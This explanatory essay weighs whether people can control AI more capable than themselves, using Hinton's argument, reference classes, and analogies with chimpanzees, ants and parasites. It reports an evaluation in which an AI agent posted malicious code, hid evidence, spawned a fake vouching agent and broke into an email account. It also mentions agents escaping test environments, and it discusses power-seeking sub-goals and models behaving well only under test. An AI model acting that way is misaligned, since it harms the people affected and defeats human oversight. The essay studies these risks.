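# Which comparisons tell us whether people can control AI systems more capable than themselves

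## The dispute and the reasoning behind it

AI safety studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and one of its central questions is whether people can control systems more capable than themselves. AI already outdoes people at many tasks, but people have not yet lived alongside systems that outdo them at nearly everything. Without that direct experience, those who argue about the question often reason from older cases that seem similar, such as humans and chimpanzees, pathogens and their hosts, institutions and the experts they employ, and biological evolution and the human species. These comparisons point to different answers, and much of the disagreement is over which of them count as similar.

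*Control* is the ability to set and enforce limits on what another party does, even against that party's aims. A prison controls its inmates in this sense, but talking a friend into a favour is not control. *Oversight* means checking an agent's work or conduct and correcting it. It is one means of control, and there are others, such as a locked door, which restrains people whether or not anyone checks on them. The *capability gap* is how far one party exceeds another in the abilities that matter for a given contest or task, so the same two parties can have a wide gap at one task and none at another. For example, a chess program is far better than its owner at chess, but the owner can still switch it off.

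### Hinton's premise

The best-known argument for pessimism comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks laid the foundations of current AI. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. That week he told CNN, in a story carried by the broadcaster KTVZ, that there are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He told The Guardian, in a passage quoted by the technology newsletter Disconnect, that he did not know any examples, and he asked readers to imagine something as far above people in intelligence as people are above a frog. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) reports that Hinton considered Covid as an example but rejected it because the virus is "not in charge". The only example he could name was a mother and her baby.

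He has repeated the point ever since. On a 2026 podcast quoted in the essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked the host how many examples he knew of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one, and the host answered "Zero". He was in Toronto for the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he found "not many examples in nature" and compared human supervision of AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

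These claims differ slightly because each wording covers a different set of past cases. "In nature" leaves out companies, courts and armies, where most optimists look for examples. "Much smarter" leaves out pairs with a modest gap in intelligence, which probably include most employers and their employees.

Written out, the argument goes like this:

- Where one party was much more intelligent than another, the less intelligent party has rarely controlled it.
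- Advanced AI will stand to people as the more intelligent party stood to the less intelligent one in those cases.
- So people will probably not control advanced AI.

Logicians call this pattern a statistical syllogism. Its premises are that a proportion *x* of the things of kind F have property G, and that this thing is an F. The conclusion is that, on that information alone, the probability that this thing has G is *x*. The kind F is the *reference class*, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. The proportion *x* is the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, but this is normal for this kind of reasoning and not an objection to it.

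A critic can dispute Hinton's record of past cases, their similarity to AI, or the inference he draws from them. Disputing the record means finding cases he missed. His premise is based on the examples he knows, and people trying to recall examples of something unusual often overlook familiar ones. For instance, hospital managers set limits on surgeons whose work they could not do themselves, but few people would think of this as a less capable party controlling a more capable one.

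In 2023, Disconnect argued that ChatGPT came nowhere near human intelligence, so the comparison with a superior mind was fantasy. That argument has become less convincing, because by 2026 Hinton could point to AI's progress on the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A stronger argument grants that AI systems are intelligent but notes that people build them, train them, and can test copies of them, which chimpanzees could never do with humans.

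Someone who denies the inference accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. The past cases may be too few to support a rate, or advanced AI may belong just as clearly to another class in which the weaker party usually stayed in charge.

### Intelligence, power, motive and control

Hinton's premise is about intelligence and control. The step from one to the other also depends on power and the wish to dominate, and the premise on its own doesn't establish either.

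Intelligence is skill at solving problems. Power is the ability to bring about effects in the world, and it also depends on money, access, legal standing and physical strength, so a brilliant prisoner may have little of it. Hinton argues that intelligence can be turned into power through talk and code. He told The Guardian that keeping an AI off the internet would not be enough, because a system that can talk to people can get them to act for it. He added on CNN that such systems will have learned manipulation from humans and can program their way around restrictions. He seems broadly right, but how much power a system could gain this way depends on what people connect it to, and a list of past cases does not help much in estimating that.

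A system more capable than people would not necessarily wish to dominate them. Hinton said in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He uses an argument about sub-goals to explain how unshared aims could lead to a struggle for control. Whatever a system's main goal is, more power makes it easier to reach, so a capable system that can set its own sub-goals will tend to seek power. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports the version Hinton gave at a conference in Las Vegas, where the two sub-goals were staying alive and getting more control. In the 2026 podcast, Hinton said a competent system would work out for itself that it needed to survive, without anyone having built in an instinct.

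He also gave Lazarus an argument from natural selection. If there are several highly capable AIs, the one that makes the most copies of itself will displace the others, and being kind to humans may not help it do so. This argument requires AIs that compete and copy themselves, whereas the sub-goal argument requires only one system that plans well.

Neither argument draws on the record of unequal pairs. Even many good counterexamples to Hinton's premise therefore don't answer the sub-goal argument, and someone who rejects that argument may still find the record worrying. The two often appear together in interviews, and readers can easily take evidence against one as evidence against both.

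Control can also fail without any wish to dominate. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto. He described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. By his account, as Field reports it, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. The person who maintained the code was in the way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The limits did not hold, so this was a failure of control by the definition above, but nothing in the account requires the agent to have had an ambition to rule.

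Something can also do enormous damage to people without controlling them, as Covid did. Hinton set Covid aside for this reason. Cases of harm and cases of control should therefore be counted separately.

Hinton's position is narrower than the slogan version of it. In August 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and caused real damage, he told CNN's Matt Egan that he did not expect people to keep control by "just outthinking them", which he called the simple way. That leaves open whether people could keep control without being the better thinkers, and nearly all of the optimists' cases are of that kind.

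### The reference class problem

Pessimists can accept that managers often control experts who know more than they do, and optimists can accept that chimpanzees do not control humans. The two sides may still disagree about how likely people are to control AI, because of what philosophers call the *reference class problem*: one case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome differs between them.

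The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century with examples from life insurance. A man of thirty might live in India and have cancer. In Venn's invented figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three figures can be correct, and each applies to him.

When one class sits inside another, the narrower class shares more with the case at hand, so its frequency is usually the better guide, unless the class is too small for its frequency to mean much. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century German philosopher of science, turned this into a rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Insurers do roughly this when they charge people in dangerous trades more but ignore which street they live on.

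Reichenbach's rule is hard to apply to AI because data runs short as soon as the class is narrowed. The class "artificial systems that exceed their human supervisors" is narrow and fits well, but its history is only a few years long and covers particular tasks. The class "pairs of unequal minds" has a very long history, but most of it is about animals. A forecaster has to choose a class somewhere between these two, and the rule doesn't specify how many cases are enough.

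It gives still less help when someone belongs to two classes that only partly overlap. Venn's example was an Englishman with tuberculosis who wonders whether to move to Madeira. Suppose living there harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis (these figures are invented too). What are his chances of benefiting?

Some arithmetic shows how little the two rates settle. Say there are 1,000 English residents, of whom the stay harms 900 and helps 100, and 1,000 consumptive residents, of whom it harms 100 and helps 900. By the English figures the man's chance of harm is 90%. By the consumptive figures it is 10%. What he wants to know is the rate among people who are both, and that depends on how many of them there are:

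| People in both classes | Harmed, at fewest | Harmed, at most | Possible rate of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% to 100% |
| 150 | 50 | 100 | 33% to 67% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If 50 people are in both classes, the stay could have harmed all of them, since they would fit among both the 900 harmed English and the 100 harmed consumptives. Or it could have helped all of them. The two rates determine how many people in both classes were harmed only if the overlap is 200, the largest possible with these figures. In general, nothing supports splitting the difference between 90% and 10%, even though it feels fair.

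Venn thought that in practice one would use the table for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. This is a judgement about causes, and he noted that it relies on knowledge from outside the two tables. Anyone who holds that a gap in intelligence matters more to the outcome than which party built the other, or the reverse, is also making a judgement about causes. That judgement may well be true, but the frequencies cannot establish it, because one needs it to choose which frequencies to use.

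In a 2007 paper, "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too", the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every major interpretation of probability runs into some form of the problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. He suggests treating probabilities as conditional from the start. The chance of harm given that the man is English and the chance of harm given that he is consumptive are then two different quantities, and they don't contradict each other. This still leaves open which one should guide his decision.

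Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, applies Hájek's point to medicine. A doctor who calls a patient's prognosis a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient it should be based on. Similarly, a researcher who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20% and calls it a personal estimate still has to decide which facts that estimate should be based on.

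### The outside view

Forecasters have a more practical tradition of reasoning from past cases, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo set out in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people tend to treat their own plans as unique. Planners take the *inside view*, reasoning from the details of the case, and their forecasts are usually too optimistic. Taking the *outside view* means setting those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out.

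Their example, which the post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces at length, is a team that Kahneman assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member how long a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall as many similar teams at a similar stage as he could, and to say what had happened to them. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. The expert also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. Nobody acted on this information, and the draft took about another eight years.

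One accurate forecast is weak evidence for a method, and in *Beware the 'inside view'* Kahneman calls the match between forecast and outcome a fluke. His more general argument for the outside view is that a base rate from a well-chosen class gives a sensible starting point, which forecasters can then adjust for the details of the project.

How far should they move it? Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes a later procedure by Lovallo and Kahneman. The forecaster picks a class, looks at the spread of outcomes in it, judges where the present project falls in that spread, and then pulls the judgement back toward the average according to how reliable such judgements have been. In arithmetic terms:

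corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past judgements of this kind and the outcomes. Suppose curriculum teams that finished took 8.5 years on average, and the team's own guess was 2 years. If *r* is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years. If *r* is 0, the estimate is the class average of 8.5 years, and if *r* is 1, it is the team's guess of 2 years.

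Planners have used the outside view for large construction projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* presents the first practical use, in transport, and Collins names the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail as later examples. The method suits such projects because cities have built many railways, the accounts record the final cost, and nobody disputes what counts as a late opening. Most importantly, the same kinds of problems keep delaying projects, even though planners can't tell in advance which ones will occur. A base rate includes the effects of causes that nobody thought to list, which is the main appeal of the outside view and a fair reason to want one for AI.

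AI control has no agreed list of comparable cases and no record of earlier judgements from which to estimate *r*. Lovallo and Kahneman call the choice of a reference class "both art and science" even for ordinary projects, and for a new kind of case the choice depends mostly on judgement.

Kahneman's question to the curriculum expert also differs from Hinton's question to his interviewers. Kahneman first asked for comparable teams and then asked how they had ended, so his count included both failures and successes. Hinton asks only for cases in which the less intelligent party was in control, so the answers don't show how many attempts there were. Suppose less intelligent parties have succeeded twice in controlling much more intelligent ones. That would be "very few examples" whether they had seriously tried five times or a thousand, but the base rate would be 40% in the first case and 0.2%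 in the second.

### Reasoning from a single case

Several of the comparisons in this dispute rest on a single case rather than a class of cases. Humans and chimpanzees are one pair of species, and evolution has produced a species capable of building AI once. A single case gives no useful frequency, but it can still support an argument by analogy, in which someone reasons from a known *source case* to an unknown *target case*. The strength of that argument comes from something other than frequency.

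Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, gave the standard account of analogy in the 1960s. Her example was the physicists' comparison of gas molecules with billiard balls. The known similarities, such as that both move and collide, make up the *positive analogy*. The known differences, such as that billiard balls are coloured and molecules are not, make up the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of the properties nobody has yet sorted into either group. An analogy is useful for these properties because it suggests what to expect of the target before anyone has looked. When AI and its would-be controllers are compared with another case, the question of who ends up in control belongs to the neutral analogy.

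Counting similarities and differences is not enough to judge whether the expectation is a good one. Hesse also required the properties to be causally related in the source. The balls' motion and hardness explain how they rebound, but their colour does not, so the difference in colour does not weaken the analogy. A *disanalogy*, in the sense that matters for an argument, is a difference that bears on the conclusion. Chimpanzees' fur is irrelevant to whether people will control AI, but the fact that chimpanzees played no part in designing humans may be very relevant. The philosopher Paul Bartha has since developed this causal requirement into explicit tests.

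Frequencies and analogies therefore fail in different ways. One contrary case barely changes a rate based on hundreds of cases, but a single important difference can defeat an argument from one case, however many similarities remain. People who confuse the two tend to answer an analogy with another analogy, as if they were adding data points. Forecasters call this exchange "reference class tennis".

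People in the dispute rely mainly on four comparisons. They usually cite humans and chimpanzees to argue that the less capable party loses control and comes to depend on the goodwill of the more capable one. They cite pathogens, parasites and infants to show that a much weaker party can sometimes steer a stronger one with little or no understanding of it. They cite institutions and their experts to argue that people can use rules, incentives and checks to stay in charge of others who know more than they do. They cite evolution and humans to warn that a process can produce an intelligent agent without passing on the aims it selected for, so training an AI system may not determine what the system goes on to pursue.

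## Humans and chimpanzees: the case that the less capable lose control

About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used this history as a warning in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that gorillas, if they could comment, would take a very negative view of their present situation, because they have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell called the question this raises the *gorilla problem*, which is whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes both the passage and the name. Russell was still using the comparison in December 2025, in the podcast interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (The Diary Of A CEO, 2025).

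Chimpanzees are a stronger example of the same point because they are more closely related to us. A human brain is only about three times the size of a great ape's, and humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA. That difference was enough to give humans control over whether chimpanzees survive. Few of the people who cleared the chimpanzees' forests had anything against them; they wanted timber and farmland. The chimpanzees couldn't have worked out what was happening, since nothing in their lives prepares them to understand the timber trade. If AI systems are to people as people are to chimpanzees, people could lose their say over the future to systems that mean them no harm and use methods they don't understand.

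Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared humans with chimpanzees throughout MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, had argued that AI could not rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. He wrote that intelligence depends on its surroundings, so a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He also argued that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power, and that most human intelligence resides in books, tools and institutions.

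Yudkowsky asked in reply why the same argument would not rule out humans. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and the cleverest of them have never built a rocket, but humans have walked on the Moon. The range of ability within one species is therefore a poor guide to what a differently built mind could do. His reply works well against a claim of impossibility, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will get as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees, because a counterexample only shows that something can happen.

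He also described how such a gap would seem to the less capable side. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a house, because they would not know how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure. This matters for oversight because a person who approves or forbids plans has to recognise what a plan would do. But the people of 1517 had the same brains as the people of 2017. They lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge, so Yudkowsky's example supports Chollet's view of where human power comes from.

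### Brains or culture

The timing of human dominance also suggests that brains alone were not enough. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman, who concludes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that cultural evolution probably made the difference. Another commenter objects that early humans already relied on cooking and other food preparation that they had to learn from each other, so they differed from chimpanzees long before they farmed. Either way, learning from others contributed a lot to human dominance. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a single human with no help or education would plausibly do worse than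 a chimpanzee in many environments.

Psychologists have tested the two explanations against each other. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes at every kind of task. If humans are specialised for learning from other people, children should start out ahead only on social tasks and gain the rest of their advantage later, from what they learn. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and cause and effect, such as keeping track of a hidden reward after the experimenter had moved it. The social tasks covered communication, learning from a demonstration and working out what someone was trying to do.

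Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social trials, the children scored about 74%, while the chimpanzees and orangutans scored between 33% and 36%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at some physical tasks, including adding quantities and using a stick to reach a reward.

This is good evidence that toddlers don't have a uniform advantage, but it doesn't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees have equal general intelligence. The chimpanzees' average age was ten, while the children's brains had years of growth ahead of them. All the testers were human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* also describes newer findings that chimpanzees look towards the place where someone with a false belief will search, and that they adjust their signals to what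 other chimpanzees know. The social gap may therefore be smaller than these scores suggest.

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested whether groups could build on earlier solutions. They gave groups a three-stage puzzle box. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best.

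| Group | Number tested | Hours with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 22 in the first year, 18 in the second | 53 | 2 | 0 |
| Children aged 3 to 4 | 35 | 2.5 | 4 | 15 |

The researchers also trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to solve all three stages, but her companions still did little better. The children behaved quite differently. They instructed each other 23 times, always in words, copied what they had seen, and gave away 215 of their rewards. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away food. All 15 children who reached the last stage had been taught, had mostly copied others, or had received a gift. Seven of the eight children who solved nothing had none of this support.

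The link between help and success is a correlation, and researchers still argue about it. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, a later paper on the same question, has the subtitle "case not closed". Horner, a primatologist quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, accepts that humans are far better at building on what others have learned, but doubts that chimpanzees lack the ability entirely.

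Brains and culture each seem to have helped the other develop, so treating them as rival explanations would oversimplify the evidence.

 

*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Under similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers think this is because animals with more chances to learn from others evolve better learning abilities, which they can also use alone. Humans had to evolve brains that were good at learning from others before they could accumulate knowledge, and most of their power over other species came from that knowledge.

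### What each answer implies for AI

If humans control chimpanzees mainly because individual humans are more intelligent, then the main thing to watch in AI is how far a single system exceeds a person, and one sufficiently capable system could be dangerous on its own. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. He takes this as evidence that human brains combine badly because speech connects them so slowly. Chess is a favorable example for his argument, though, because one person can hold the whole problem in mind, which nobody could do with a Moon landing.

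If culture explains most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees, people might seem safer from AI. One commenter on the forum post argues that AI can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and humans already do. In the commenter's view, AI could only do it faster. Another points out that someone in 1950 with the code and computing power to train a modern language model might have got little out of it, because there was no internet for it to learn from. On this view, AI comes from human culture and still depends on it, much as Chollet thought.

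But speed could be enough. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as a third commenter notes, while an AI system could copy itself in seconds or minutes. A fourth imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on, and expects to be lost within a few of those days. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Chollet: every newborn human has to start from scratch "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". The children in Dean's study passed on a solution through talk and imitation, one child at a time, whereas a copied AI system starts with everything the original had learned. The cultural explanation, which Chollet offered as a reason for calm, therefore implies that AI has an advantage in the ability that set humans apart from chimpanzees.

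It also suggests controlling how AI systems share knowledge and how many of them run. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, but what one copy learns during a job reaches the others only if it can leave them notes or someone trains the lesson into the next version. People can monitor or close those channels and, as long as they control the computers, limit how many copies run. If humans got their power from shared knowledge and numbers, these limits may matter as much as limits on how capable each system is.

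### Leopards, mice and orangutans

Humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of species, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers others. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions but don't dominate either, and are sometimes killed by them. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others or is safe from them. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent.

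These pairs count against the simple rule that the more intelligent species ends up in control. The post suggests instead that humans crossed a threshold that other animals did not, and that a gap in intelligence matters most when one species is above the threshold and the other is below it. The post treats it as an open question whether there is another such threshold between humans and advanced AI, and nobody has given a good reason to be 90% confident that there is. The threshold idea also limits what we can learn from leopards and mice, because those animals are all below the threshold, and there is no living pair of species in which both are above it.

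Another commenter doubts that contests between species resemble chess, where the better player wins and the other loses everything. In the Hawk-Dove model, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, two animals want something worth *V*, and losing a fight costs *C*. Hawks fight and doves back down. When *C* is larger than *V*, the population settles at a point where hawks and doves do equally well:

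share of hawks = *V* / *C*

With *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, a fifth of the animals fight. If *C*, the harm from injury, is only 4, half of them do. Restraint depends on how much harm the rivals can do to each other, and chimpanzees can do almost none to humanity. The model assumes evenly matched rivals, so it can't be applied directly to people and AI, but it suggests why a weaker party should care about what it can credibly threaten. The commenter adds that in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, a driver who visibly cannot swerve beats a cleverer one who can. People might use their control of electricity and computers in this way, if a more capable system couldn't take it from them first.

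Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, objected to a different step. He argued on Twitter that intelligence has nothing to do with the drive to dominate. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have that drive, he wrote, because they evolved in hierarchical social groups. Orangutans are "pretty darn smart" but lack it because they are not a social species. He expects people to design AI without the drive, so that it is like a brilliant employee who doesn't want the boss's job.

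Forss and colleagues' study complicates this example, because the more sociable species, the Sumatran orangutan, was also the better problem solver. LeCun is still right that being good at solving problems doesn't entail wanting a higher rank. But people took forest from chimpanzees without wanting to outrank them, and orangutans have lost forest to palm oil growers who wanted the land. LeCun's point removes one reason to expect a struggle for control, but it doesn't answer Hinton's sub-goal argument.

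### Chimpanzees did not build humans

The most important difference between the two cases is that chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them. Carlsmith gives this difference more weight than the example of the mice.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a disaster that requires three conditions at once: a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, a goal that almost everyone would oppose, and resistance to being changed or shut down. It then cites Russell's gorilla problem to explain why people would probably lose the resulting conflict. The fate of the gorillas bears mainly on who would win that conflict. It is little evidence of whether a system would have such a goal or resist being changed or shut down, which are the conditions developers try to prevent.

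Chimpanzees also never had control over humans to lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists several ways of losing control, including becoming unable to set or reset a system's goals and a breakdown in the loop of observing and correcting the system. Both require a controller who could once do these things. People start with this control over AI, so the question is whether they can keep it as the systems improve.

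The usual reply is that people can build something without understanding it. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Nate Soares of MIRI, contrasts systems that people "craft" with systems that they "grow". Developers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody can simply read the model's aims off those numbers.

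This reply is correct, but understanding is not always necessary. Breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, by watching how each generation behaved and choosing which animals to breed. Developers can do something similar, and a commenter on the forum post notes that they can test what a model would do far more precisely than anyone could test a person. But a more capable system, unlike a dog, might know what it is being selected for and behave well only while people are testing it. Carlsmith calls it "a substantially further question" whether people's control over the process will be good enough. The disanalogy means that we can't infer our fate directly from the chimpanzees', and answering his question requires evidence about AI systems themselves.

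### Ants that get what they ask for

Even if training succeeds, people may lack the concepts to say what they want. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, explores this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs narrated by these humans, each with a different set of instructions.

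In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them next to the colonies to be killed. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Other memoirs have tighter rules. When humans may only give the ants information, they can tell them where food is but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. If they may only take actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

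Rules stated in terms the ants understand would prevent the anteater farms but also rule out the medicine, while looser rules would leave the important decisions to the humans. The chimpanzee disanalogy does not remove this trade-off, because Conitzer assumes from the start that the ants succeeded in shaping what the humans do. He accepts that the analogy is "very much broken" as an explanation of how they could have done so.

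The comparison with ants is open to the objection that people are not much like ants. Ants can't ask what a fungus is, whereas someone from 1517 could learn enough physics to understand an air conditioner. Conitzer considers whether people could keep extending their understanding through language and culture, perhaps with help from AI. He finds this more plausible than the idea that intelligence stops just above the human level, but he doubts that everything important is within human reach, and cites the difficulty people still have in grasping quantum physics intuitively. He also suggests that many researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind, such as a system that is far better than people at engineering but not at everything. People could still understand many of that system's choices if someone explained them, so the problem ants face would be less severe for people.

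### From one case to a rate

Chimpanzees lost control over their future to humans, who never set out to take it. Such a loss therefore doesn't require hostility. But this one case tells us little about how often the less intelligent party loses control, as a simple calculation shows.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet explains Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next result from a short record. If an outcome has occurred *M* times and failed to occur *N* times, its probability next time is

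(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

With no cases, the rule gives 1/2. Counting humans and chimpanzees as one case in which the more intelligent species took charge raises this to 2/3. Adding chimpanzees and leopards, and chimpanzees and mice, as two cases in which it did not lowers the answer to 2/5. The rule also assumes that all the cases come from the same process with one fixed frequency, which people dispute when they argue over the reference class. People also chose the chimpanzee example because of its outcome rather than at random.

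Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He estimates the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 using six separate premises, rather than this argument. The premises concern what people will build, what those systems will pursue and whether anyone can correct them in time. His estimate was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% a year later.

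## Pathogens, parasites and infants: weaker parties that steer stronger ones

In January 2025, a reader's letter in The Guardian offered coronaviruses as a counterexample to Hinton's claim that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Coronaviruses have no brain, yet in 2020 one of them led people across most of the world to close schools, offices and borders.

Hinton was right to set Covid aside. The biggest change in people's behaviour was staying at home to stop the virus from spreading, whereas a virus that controlled people would have increased their contact with others. Coughing is a better example, because the sick person's own behaviour helps the virus reach someone else.

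The coronavirus example conflates three relations. A weaker party can harm a stronger one, bias one of its behaviours, or direct it towards ends that the weaker party chooses. Oversight requires direction, because a supervisor must be able to forbid what she previously allowed. Covid harmed people and made them cough, but it could not direct them, because a cough always has the same effect.

### How parasites steer their hosts

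Parasites that live in or on animals are stronger cases than coronaviruses. Del Giudice (2019), in *Invisible Designers*, reports that the ability to manipulate a host's behaviour has evolved independently at least 20 times, in organisms as different as viruses, fungi, worms and wasps. Fossil ants suggest that some of today's methods were well established 30 to 50 million years ago.

Many of these parasites need their host to be eaten by the next host. Others need their host to take them somewhere. Horsehair worms, for example, grow inside crickets but breed in water. An infected cricket seeks out water and jumps in, which releases the worm and usually kills the cricket. Some wasps use their host to guard their young. One kind lays its eggs in ladybirds and injects a virus with them. When the larva has left the ladybird's body to spin a cocoon, the virus paralyses the ladybird until the adult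 wasp emerges.

The jewel wasp, which feeds its young on cockroaches, is one of the best-studied manipulators. It first stings the cockroach in the thorax, briefly paralysing the front legs so that the cockroach can't fend it off. It then stings the brain, injecting venom that contains dopamine and other substances that block or imitate the cockroach's own chemical signals. For about half an hour, the cockroach cleans itself vigorously while the wasp looks for a nest. When the wasp returns, the cockroach is sluggish. It can still walk but rarely starts on its own. The wasp bites off the cockroach's antennae, leads it to the nest and lays an egg on it. The cockroach stays there, and the larva eats it alive.

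The wasp comes close to directing the cockroach, since it picks the nest and the cockroach goes there. But the two insects are similar in size, and nobody would call the cockroach much more intelligent than the wasp. Del Giudice thinks the similar size partly explains how the wasp can do this, because a much smaller parasite could not spare the resources to make that much dopamine.

Parasites that are far simpler than their hosts can usually produce only one fixed behaviour in them, or at most a fixed sequence. Spiny-headed worms live in gammarids, small shrimp-like crustaceans, and have to end up inside a bird. Early in the infection, the worms seem to make gammarids harder for predators to catch. Later, infected gammarids swim towards the light and cling to objects at the surface, where birds can easily catch them. The worm's effect changes with its stage of growth, but the worm could not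 produce a third behaviour if circumstances required one.

### Simple signals and the defences against them

Worms can steer gammarids because a single chemical sets off the whole pattern of behaviour. When researchers inject serotonin into uninfected gammarids, the animals behave like infected ones. Small brains rely on such shortcuts. An insect, for example, has little room for neurons and little energy to run them, so a few "command" neurons control complicated behaviour. Anything that acts on those neurons or their chemicals can trigger the same behaviour.

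Larger animals can afford more protection. Del Giudice sorts the possible defences into four groups, each with its own costs or weak points:

| Defence | Example | Cost or weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict access to the brain | The blood-brain barrier keeps many parasites out and pumps out foreign chemicals | Nerves and immune cells still have to get through, and parasites use the same routes |
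| Make manipulation expensive | The brain needs more of a chemical for the same effect, or uses one that is toxic to microbes | The host's own signals cost more, and toxic ones can damage its neurons |
| Complicate the signals | A behaviour requires several chemicals together, or pulses with the right timing | More parts to build and maintain, and more that can go wrong |
| Withstand the attack | Backup pathways, and feedback that brings a chemical back to its normal level | Slower and less flexible behaviour |

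Complicated signals may be especially effective at protecting a host from parasites. In an evolutionary model by Chastain and colleagues, which Del Giudice describes, the time a parasite needed to break its host's signaling code rose steeply, in some cases exponentially, as the code became more elaborate. Rats seem to have such a code, since raising the dopamine in a rat's brain does not reproduce a parasite's effects and, if anything, makes the rat more cautious.

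Del Giudice acknowledges that much of this is speculative. Backup pathways also protect against strokes, and timed pulses can carry more information than a steady flow, so either could have evolved even without parasites. The pattern he wants to explain is better established. The striking cases of complex manipulation come from insects, small crustaceans and snails, and he finds none in large warm-blooded animals. In humans, he finds no established case of manipulation that evolved for the parasite's benefit, apart from simple symptoms such as coughing and scratching.

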